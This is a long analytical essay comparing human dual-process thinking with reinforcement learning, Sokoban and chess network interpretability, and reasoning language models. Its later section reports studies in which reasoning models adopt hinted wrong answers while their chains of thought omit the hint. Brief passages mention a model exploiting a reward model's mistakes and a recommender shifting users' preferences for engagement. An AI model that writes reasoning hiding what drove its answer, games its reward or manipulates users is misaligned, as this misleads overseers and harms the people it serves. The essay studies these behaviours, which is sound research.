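In AlphaZero, the policy and the search have the same goal, winning, and training reduces their disagreements. People often describe the conflict between impulse and deliberation as one between competing goals, such as eating a doughnut and keeping to a diet. Better information would not necessarily settle that conflict.

Economists represent this with dual-self models, in which one person has two sets of preferences. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, extended these models to sequences of actions. In his basic example, a person on a diet chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, while System 2 values the doughnut at −1 and the kale at 1. System 2 can overrule System 1, but this takes effort:

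V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ × [r₁(System 1's favourite) − r₁(a)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, and ψ measures how heavily the need for self-control counts against an option. Eating the doughnut needs no self-control, so its value is −1. The kale's value is 1 − ψ, so the person chooses it only if ψ is at most 2.

Both systems give less weight to later rewards, and System 1 discounts them more. Suppose a day's delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, and ψ is 3.

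| When the person will eat | Value of the doughnut | Value of the kale | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | −1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Doughnut |
| **Tomorrow** | −0.99 | 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 | Kale |

The same person therefore eats a doughnut today but would order kale for tomorrow. This also explains why people pay to limit their own options, for example by hiring a trainer to get them out of bed.

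Peysakhovich then simulated an agent walking on a grid that contained a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The agent took a detour around the doughnut to reach the kale, but ate the doughnut if it started close by. He used its movements to test inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The standard version assumes the agent has a single set of rewards. Even with 50 paths from every starting square, it inferred that the agent liked doughnuts, because a single set of rewards could not otherwise account for the agent sometimes eating one. An automated assistant relying on this result might offer a doughnut to someone who would be better off with nothing.

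A version that allowed for two systems correctly found that only System 1 liked doughnuts. But this version could make the same mistake as the standard method if it used the wrong assumption about whether System 1 foresees that System 2 will overrule it later.

These results come from simulated agents whose true rewards Peysakhovich chose. With real people, someone would have to decide which preferences count. He assumes that System 2's rewards represent the person's real interests, but a person who always keeps to a diet may also be missing something they value.

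Both systems in this model plan ahead, so they differ in their aims, not in how they choose. Peysakhovich suggests that the aims might differ because the systems learn differently. A model-free System 1 could learn from a few doughnuts that they taste good, but the harm to the diet comes too late for it to learn from. A model-based System 2 could include that harm in its calculation. If this is right, making the harm immediate should weaken the impulse, whereas the impulse might remain if System 1 really has its own aims.

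### How much can the mapping leave out?

A supporter of the mapping can reply that it compares computational roles, so it need not reproduce every human feature, such as pupil dilation. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the method. Trappenberg applies these levels to Kahneman's systems. At the level of the problem, System 1 automates repetitive tasks, and System 2 finds solutions in new situations.

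This is a good answer to objections about how brains and computers work, but a poor one to objections about which problems they solve. Multiplying two numbers is a different problem from choosing an action, so the match fails at the level where the supporter claims it. A conflict of aims is also a difference in the problem, because rewards partly define a reinforcement-learning problem.

The supporter can still limit the claim to situations in which people repeatedly choose between actions and learn from the results. One such situation is Kahneman's example of a visitor who rents a car at Heathrow and hears that people drive on the left in Britain. If the visitor has always driven on the right, the mapping predicts that the old reactions will persist despite this information. It also predicts that the visitor will have to concentrate to overrule them, will make more mistakes when distracted,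 and will find driving on the left easier with practice.

Even if System 1 corresponds to a policy and System 2 to planning, a driver who steers automatically may still have expectations about what other cars will do. A driver who is concentrating may just be repeating "keep left" rather than comparing possible routes. And if a driver turns into the wrong lane, an observer should not infer that they wanted to be there.

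## Can an agent trained without a model learn to plan, or act with intent?

"Model-free" describes how a network was trained. Model-free training makes actions that led to reward more likely, but it does not limit how the network computes them when it acts. If predicting where a box will end up leads to better moves, training strengthens the connections that make the prediction, even though nobody gave the network a world model. A trained policy, which the mapping assigns to System 1, could therefore contain the planning that the mapping assigns to System 2.

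A table of cached values can't carry out such a calculation, but a neural network with many layers could. A recurrent network could also continue the calculation across several steps, because it carries its internal activity over from one step to the next. To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it. They have done this most thoroughly with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

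### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on this game with a model-free algorithm. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its internal activity forms a grid that matches the board, but no part of the design simulates moves or searches a tree.

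The researchers judged planning by its effects rather than its mechanism. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data and improve with more computing time. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had not seen. A rival design with a built-in component for simulating future steps solved 84%. The network trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

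To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent that only looked up answers would not benefit from seeing the same board again, but an agent using learned rules of thumb might, if it needed several passes to reach an answer. The improvement therefore does not prove that the network plans. A network without recurrence also solved 96% of the easier levels, so most of them may not require much planning.

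### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a network of the same design and examined its internal activity. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets these evaluations influence what it does. The definition does not specify how the agent makes its predictions, so it does not require a separate world model.

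They first looked for the plan with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict one particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square.

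Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a classifier makes no misses and no false alarms. Averaged over the five possible answers, the best box probe scored 0.93 and the best agent probe 0.86. Probes given the square itself instead of the network's activity scored 0.25 and 0.23. Because one square contains little information about the future, the researchers also gave the probes data from the eight neighbouring squares. This raised the box score from 0.25 to 0.52 for probes given the board, but only from 0.93 to 0.95 for those given the network's activity. The network had evidently already computed much of the route and stored each part of it at the matching square.

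The researchers then drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board to watch the plans form. The arrows usually made connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, they first traced an obvious route that a wall blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. In others, the network switched which box it would push to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels, the predictions became more accurate with each pass through the layers.

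The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, so Bush and colleagues compared the process to a parallel search from both ends. Such a search can save a lot of work. If a puzzle has three options per step and a ten-step solution, a search from one end may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, but two searches that meet in the middle need only examine 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

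This evidence didn't establish whether the arrows influenced the agent's decisions or merely accompanied them. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either. The agent normally chose the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent completed the level by the long route after this change, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

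| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own route, with the probe's patterns** | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| **The agent's own route, with random patterns** | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| **A box's route, with the probe's patterns** | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| **A box's route, with random patterns** | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes diverted the agent too, and some worked far better than others. But the probe's patterns worked much more often, and when the researchers read the plan again after a change, it showed the new route. The plan therefore helps to cause the behaviour.

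Another set of 200 levels was designed so that agents that act too quickly fail. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without extra thinking time, but it solved the vast majority when it had to wait before moving. Adding the right piece of the plan by hand could also let it solve levels without the wait.

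This resembles a person whose first impulse is wrong and who does better after stopping to think. But in the network, the same connections produce both the quick answer and the later one, which comes from running them for longer. The network has no separate planner that could override its policy.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied another network of this kind at about the same time (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. Training had apparently taught it to delay so that it could compute for longer.

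They were less sure that the network was searching. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They could not find a stored value for each plan, or several complete plans held at once. Thinking time also did not help most on the levels that required the most work from a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improved a single plan using rules of thumb.

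A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the mechanism in the network's connections. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a grid for "right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

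The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Fixed connections copy each mark to the next square in the direction of travel, forward from a box or backward from a target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

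The connections in the second step encode where a box ends up when the agent pushes it. They are part of a world model, although the training algorithm never used one. The numbers also act somewhat like values, because the network uses them to choose between routes. But they leave out the length of the route, even though each step slightly reduced the agent's reward in training. The network usually picks a short route because the two ends of the route meet sooner. If each end grew by one square per pass, a route of six squares would be complete after three passes and one of ten squares after five. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

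These results weaken the earlier doubt about search, since the network represents competing route segments and selects between them. But it does not add up the rewards of each complete plan, as the planner in the spoiled-food example does. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. They found a similar mechanism in four other networks they trained.

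### Looking ahead in chess

A chess network can look ahead even though chess has no single final position from which to search backward. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with its tree search switched off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

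The researchers made a slightly altered version of each puzzle in which the right move was less attractive. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the altered position. The result depended unusually strongly on the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there in a middle layer could lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%, while the largest effect from any unrelated square would on average have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

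Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of future moves inside the network, up to the seventh move counting both players, although the probe used to detect them was much less accurate for the seventh. Damaging the information about one good line often made the network choose another, which suggests that it evaluates more than one line. The distance it looked ahead and the parts of the network involved depended heavily on the type of position.

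Leela's policy network, however, learned to copy the results of tree search, so it is an example of distillation, not of planning learned without a model. It appears to have learned some of the look-ahead that produced those results, as well as the results themselves. A network that copies a planner therefore need not be the simple lookup that the spoiled-food example assumed.

A network can also find the correct move at one layer and output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer play, and many of the lost solutions began with a sacrifice. Weakening this preference for safety led the network to solve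 71.7% of these puzzles.

In Kahneman's account, deliberation can correct a hasty first answer, but in these puzzles the network found an answer by looking ahead and then chose a different one because of a learned preference. Evidence that a network contains a planning computation therefore does not show that planning determines its actions.

### Planning or stored patterns?

A network that had only stored patterns could still play well, and a probe might be able to predict its next moves. The better evidence for planning is that the Sokoban network revises routes that won't work, plays better when given more time, and changes its behaviour when researchers change the predicted route. It also adjusted its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, much as a planner would after updating its map.

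A sceptic can accept these results and still say that the network has learned clever local rules for spreading marks across a grid. This objection is partly about what to call planning, since spreading marks from both ends is a real way to find a route. But it also identifies a limit, because the rules of Sokoban and the attraction of the targets are built into the network's connections. The network can replan when the layout changes, but it would probably fail a devaluation test. If one target became worthless, the network would probably keep pushing boxes to it, because nothing in its input represents what a target is worth.

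The network's design also suits the game unusually well, because the network's memory has the same shape as the board and pushing a box affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

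In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that searched for food in a large arena, avoided predators and saw only their immediate surroundings. After exploring, the agents returned to remembered food by direct routes, and the researchers tested whether the agents' internal activity could be used to predict their future positions. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments provide, because a remembered destination could produce the same behaviour, and the researchers did not change a plan to see whether the agent followed the new one. Some agents had also received extra training in tracking their own position.

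AI agents have since repeated part of the Sokoban study. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents the research question and a trained network, but withheld the findings and web access. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did best at probing and did not discover the search from both ends. The original paper might have been in the training data of the agents' language models, but other research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20%, so memory alone does not explain the result. Chung also worked on the original study, and the scoring measured agreement with it, so this is not a fully independent check.

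### Can a habit be intentional?

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, start from the opposite assumption, that a model-free agent looks up its actions without predicting anything and so resembles System 1. They argue that it can still act intentionally, because people act intentionally without deliberating. For example, someone who locks the front door out of habit still does it on purpose.

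The question matters because some laws define an offence by its purpose. Fraud, for example, involves an intention to deceive. Ashton and Franklin argue that if nobody can attribute intent to an algorithm, such laws become unenforceable when an algorithm deceives someone.

Ashton and Franklin test their view against a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want the outcome, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent rewarded for an outcome could be said to want it, and that training could supply the belief, since the agent came to favour the action because it had led to the outcome. But they add that "perhaps we are stretching belief too far", because an agent without a model does not know what its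 action will do.

The cached agent in the spoiled-food example shows why this doubt is serious. It stores only an expected reward, so one could perhaps say that it believes turning left will be rewarded. But it has no belief about food, and legal questions about intent usually concern whether someone intended a particular result, such as an injury or a false impression.

A history of reward does not fill this gap. Young sunflowers turn towards the sun because plants that did so in the past left more offspring, but a sunflower does not believe that turning will bring it light. The comparison with human habits is weak for a similar reason. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whose account Ashton and Franklin rely, requires a conscious intention at the start of the action or earlier. The person at the front door once meant to keep burglars out, whereas a model-free agent has only a reward that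 somebody else chose.

Duff also offers a test of failure, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin suggest applying this test to agents that store values by asking what would disappoint them. The prediction error is a natural measure of disappointment. When the cached agent expects 10 and receives 0, the error is −10. But if somebody replaces the food with a drink that is also worth 10, the error is zero, so the missing food does not count as a failure. By this test too, the agent intends at most to obtain reward.

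Ashton and Franklin suggest that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. Investigators can use that environment to find out which results made an action worth repeating, including results that were only a means to the reward. For instance, a recommender system rewarded for keeping users engaged might change their preferences if engagement requires it. This is useful evidence about what the system learned to bring about, but on this account the knowledge of consequences is outside the agent, whereas Duff's definition concerns what the agent itself believes.

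The Sokoban network satisfies the definition better because it predicts consequences. In the corridor levels, after enough thinking time, it pushes the first box aside and goes in to reach the second. The prediction is inside the network and helps to cause the action, as the belief clause requires. Whether such a prediction counts as a belief is still open to argument, but a model-free agent can no longer be assumed to lack one. In the chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong, part of the network represents the winning line, but the network doesn't act on it, so finding a prediction inside an agent is not enough to establish intent.

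### Does AlphaGo pursue a win or follow habits?

People interested in AI safety have had a similar dispute online about AlphaGo, which combines a policy network with a search. One participant, who saw AlphaGo as choosing moves for their consequences, was puzzled that it played better with a policy network that seemed only to imitate normal moves. Others replied that the policy saves work by choosing which moves to examine. This differs from choosing which move to play, because a surprising move may be worth examining even if it usually turns out to be bad.

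Another dispute was over whether its successor, AlphaZero, pursues the reward it was trained on. One side argued that it need not, because the search relies on a network's estimates, and the network may have learned to favour something that used to accompany winning, such as capturing pieces. The other side replied that the network is only a cache for the search, and that a long enough search would reach the ends of games, where the actual results replace the estimates and correct their errors. It also pointed out that such programs, when ahead, give up territory or pieces if that makes victory more certain.

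That behaviour does not settle the question, because a network trained on wins and losses could learn the same style of play as a habit. The argument about a long enough search is correct in principle, but in a real game the program stops searching long before most lines reach the end of the game, so what it pursues depends partly on the estimates and preferences it has learned.

Sandmann and colleagues tested a case in which the learned preference and the winning move conflict. They gave the complete Leela program, including its tree search, the puzzles that its network had got wrong. With little time to search, the program played safe, as its network had learned to do. It found the winning moves when given enough time, but it needed less search when it used the move preferences from the network's second-to-last layer instead of its final output.

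## Is a language model that reasons before answering doing System 2 thinking?

AlphaGo and Leela deliberate by running a search program that uses a neural network. A reasoning model needs no such program. It is a language model that has learned to write out its working, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Many AI researchers call this System 2 thinking, and call an immediate answer System 1. Kahneman's remark in 2020 that deep learning could not reason concerned networks that answered immediately, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning models do System 2 thinking. But the reinforcement-learning mapping equates System 2 with planning, and a model can write a long chain of thought without comparing any possible actions.

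### A policy over tokens

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy:

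π(next token | the question and everything written so far)

A model that answers 27 × 14 immediately has to compute 378 in one or two passes through its network. If it first writes 27 × 4 = 108 and 27 × 10 = 270, it can use that text as working memory and only has to add the two numbers.

The slow process is therefore the fast policy run many times, with 5,000 passes for a chain of 5,000 tokens. AlphaGo Zero's search also consists mostly of running a network repeatedly, but a separate program keeps the tree, counts the simulations and uses the counts to choose a move. In a reasoning model, the same network writes the attempts, the comments on them and the final answer. The model doesn't need a world model to work out which state an action leads to, because the next state is always the old text plus one token, but it is hard to know which text will lead to a correct answer.

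Long chains of reasoning take a lot of computation. Most language models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the chain's length. A chain of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 needs about 50 million.

Engineers can also put a language model inside an explicit search, as in AlphaProof. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025) uses a tree search to reduce a model's false statements. Such programs fit the mapping about as well as AlphaGo does, but models that only generate text, without a search, are harder to classify.

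### How training lengthened the chain

The company DeepSeek showed that model-free training can produce long chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero started as an ordinary language model and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its successor, R1, had further training to make its reasoning readable.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for placing the reasoning between markers before the answer. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It chose not to use another neural network for scoring, because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit that network's mistakes.

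For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm compared each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 responses are correct, and each correct response gets a reward of 1 and each incorrect one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct responses more likely and every token in the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If only one response is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

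This is model-free learning, like the REINFORCE algorithm that Anthony and colleagues tried on Hex.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. This is probably because responses that checked a step or tried another method were correct more often, so training made such responses more common. At one point the model suddenly began using "wait" much more often when going back over its work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

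### Why would an agent learn to think?

A chain of thought earns no reward by itself and changes nothing in the world, so it is not obvious why training on rewards should produce one. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) worked out when it will. They extended the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards, to what they call a thought MDP.

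In a thought MDP, the agent has a thought state τ and an environment state *s*. Ordinary actions can change *s* and produce a reward, while thought actions change only τ and produce no reward. The policy depends on both states, so changing τ can change how the agent acts in the same environment state. For a language model, the tokens that count towards the answer are ordinary actions, and the reasoning tokens that the checker ignores are thought actions.

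Every step, including a step of thought, multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount γ < 1. Hanna and Corrado use this to prove that an optimal policy never thinks. If an agent thinks for three steps and then turns left, it receives only γ³ times what it would have gained by turning left immediately, so it would do better to skip the thoughts. The proof assumes that no reward is negative, since otherwise an agent could think forever to put off a punishment.

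Thinking can still help an agent that has not yet learned the best policy. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent's current policy is worth 0.5 in its present thought state and 0.6 in another thought state that it can reach with one thought action. Thinking is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than 0.5, so the agent learns to think unless an ordinary action is worth even more. If the other thought state were worth only 0.55, thinking would be worth 0.495, which is less than the current policy's 0.5.

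The agent must already contain the better policy, because a thought action only switches to it. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten squares and a goal at the right end. The agent walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of learning, it first switches thought state and then walks right. After four rounds, it walks right without thinking when it is near the goal, and after ten it never thinks. This resembles a person who deliberates at first and acts automatically after practice.

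A language model may never reach that last stage. In the proof, the agent can learn any action for any combination of *s* and τ, but a real network can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. For example, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose five four-digit numbers to add. If a network can't add five numbers in one pass, its best available policy is to write down partial sums.

The discount factor also affects how long a model learns to reason. With a discount factor of 0.9 per token, a correct answer after 100 tokens of reasoning would earn less than 0.003% of its full reward, so no model would learn to write thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's training formula has no discount, and a correct answer earned the same reward however long the reasoning before it, up to the maximum length.

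### Addition and a small grid

To check whether existing language models meet their condition, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. One version of the prompt contained only the problem, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. The other also included the partial sums 8599, 13536 and 20018, which left only 20018 + 6850 to add. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 5% right without the partial sums and 96% with them. All eleven models did better with the partial sums, though Tulu-2-7B still got only 28.5% right.

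The researchers supplied the partial sums themselves, and the sums were always correct. The experiment therefore shows that a good thought state helps these models a great deal, as the theory requires, but not that the models would have reached it on their own. Hanna and Corrado did not go on to train the models.

Hanna and Corrado trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid, where it could move or output the letter A, B or C. The letters had no effect on the grid. The agent first learned to imitate another agent, which changed its letter at random and headed for the bottom right corner after outputting A and for the top left after outputting B. Hanna and Corrado then rewarded the first agent only for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, a task it had never practised as a whole.

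The agent learned to output A, walk to the bottom right, output B, then walk to the top left. Agents without the early training never learned the task. An agent with the same early training but no access to the letters learned far more slowly. It could still learn the task because its own movements could work as cues. For example, after two or three steps down, it tended to keep heading for the bottom right corner.

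The letters work like the words "keep left" that a driver repeats to herself in an unfamiliar country. They help the agent do the right thing, but the agent doesn't predict where A will take it or compare A with B before choosing. Hanna and Corrado say that thinking and planning both improve the choice in the agent's current situation, but that thinking, as they define it, involves no look-ahead. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) applies a similar idea to classification. Its network improves its answer by revising its probabilities for the possible labels over several steps, without searching through future actions.

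### The case for calling it System 2

Chains of thought share several features with the activities that Kahneman assigned to System 2. A model writes them one step at a time, they take more computation than an immediate answer, and they help most on hard problems. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), switching on reasoning cut some kinds of error in physics simulations to between a third and a fifth of their former number, while one model wrote 21 times as many tokens. Much of the extra text can be unnecessary. *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025) examined competition problems that an ordinary model also solved. The ordinary model used 770 tokens on average, while three reasoning models used between 3,610 and 6,067.

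Reasoning can also protect a model from influences that sway people's quick judgments. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested small changes in how a choice is presented and found that more reasoning made the strongest models less susceptible to them. However, even the low reasoning setting for OpenAI's GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one.

Reasoning models tend to produce the longest chains of thought on the problems that take people longest. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, a team led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlation between human time and DeepSeek-R1's token counts as 0.57 on average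 within a problem type and 0.97 across types, though the latter is based on only seven points.

Longer questions take longer to read, which could make people's response times match how much models write without any similarity in thinking. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) accounted for this, and the match remained highly significant for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people took 31% longer over harder content-moderation decisions, and six models wrote between 51% and 306% more. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with invented words.

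Critics of the MIT study pointed out that models write long chains of reasoning even for 2 + 2, which suggests they are wordy by habit. Hu and Wang tested this with two models at three settings of reasoning effort. The setting barely changed the length of the chains for arithmetic, but harder sums produced longer chains than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. Hu and Wang concluded that training had already fixed how much the models write for each kind of problem, which would make even the amount of deliberation part of a learned policy.

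These comparisons measure how long the work takes. Kahneman's main test of whether a task requires effort was whether another task interferes with it, which a token count doesn't measure. Long multiplication also takes people longer when the numbers have more digits, although it involves no planning.

Language models' recent achievements are the best evidence that they can do System 2 work. In *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) argued that neural networks, including language models, belong to System 1 and need a symbolic system to serve as System 2. She cited their unreliable arithmetic and failures in formal reasoning, among other evidence. Fifteen months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news'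 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

If a person had contributed as much to such a proof, we would say they had used System 2. Riedmiller could reply that Lean is a symbolic program, so the proof came from the kind of combination she recommends, but Lean only checks steps that something else has to find. Her claim that language models are limited to System 1 is therefore hard to maintain if System 2 means the ability to reason through difficult problems. The models may still reason by a different process from the one the mapping describes.

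### Does the model plan?

A reasoning model's design does not require it to forecast or evaluate anything. A tree search must score the positions it reaches, and those scores determine its move, but a language model can write "this approach fails" and then use the approach anyway, because the sentence affects later tokens only in the ways the model learned during training.

Some chains contain something like planning. In DeepSeek's example of the "aha moment", R1-Zero stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and went back to the beginning to check its steps. R1-Zero also learned to explore alternative solutions. If a model proposes a method, works out what it leads to, and switches to another method because it finds a contradiction, the chain meets the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban. A chain that carries out long multiplication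 doesn't meet this definition, and neither do the letters on the grid.

A model might also plan inside its network without writing the plan down, as the Sokoban agent did, so its written reasoning may leave out planning that took place. The reasoning may also describe an evaluation that had no influence on the answer.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

R1-Zero's reward depended on its answers, so training did not directly reward it for describing accurately how it reached them. Its chains of thought sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell slightly. Fedorenko's team noticed that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct, and suggested that the real computation is probably not done in language.

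Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the faithfulness of 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, and again with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

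In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged hints from supposedly stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own earlier answers only 35.5% of the time.

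These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here but 39% in an earlier experiment by Chen and co-authors, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. Young also didn't include a neutral sentence as a control, so some models may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. Still, the results show that a chain of thought can look like a complete argument while leaving out something that decided the answer.

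People also explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Hu and Wang similarly compare a chain of thought to what people say when they describe their thinking aloud, and argue that it need not show the underlying computation any more clearly than such reports do.

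The comparison weakens the objection that an unfaithful chain of thought cannot be part of System 2 thinking. Kahneman identified System 2 by effort and attention, not by accurate self-knowledge. He also thought System 2 often just endorses what System 1 suggests. A model that adopts the professor's answer and then writes an argument for it behaves in much the same way.

Unlike the shoppers, who explained a choice they had already made, a model writes its chain before the answer and reads it while answering, so the chain can influence the answer even if it leaves something out. Researchers have to change the chain to find out whether it does. Young describes an experiment by Lanham and co-authors, who cut chains short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. In Hanna and Corrado's addition problems, the written partial sums clearly affected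 the answers. Where changing the chain makes no difference, the model may have settled on its answer before writing, and the slow process would then display reasoning without producing the answer.

### Turning reasoning into quick answers

If a chain of thought is the slow process, engineers should be able to distil it into a fast one, as Anthony and colleagues distilled search in Hex. In 2024, researchers did this with the language model Llama 2, using a method called System 2 distillation. The model answered each training question several times by a slow method, such as rephrasing the question before answering it. The researchers kept the majority answer, threw away the intermediate text and trained the same model to give that answer directly.

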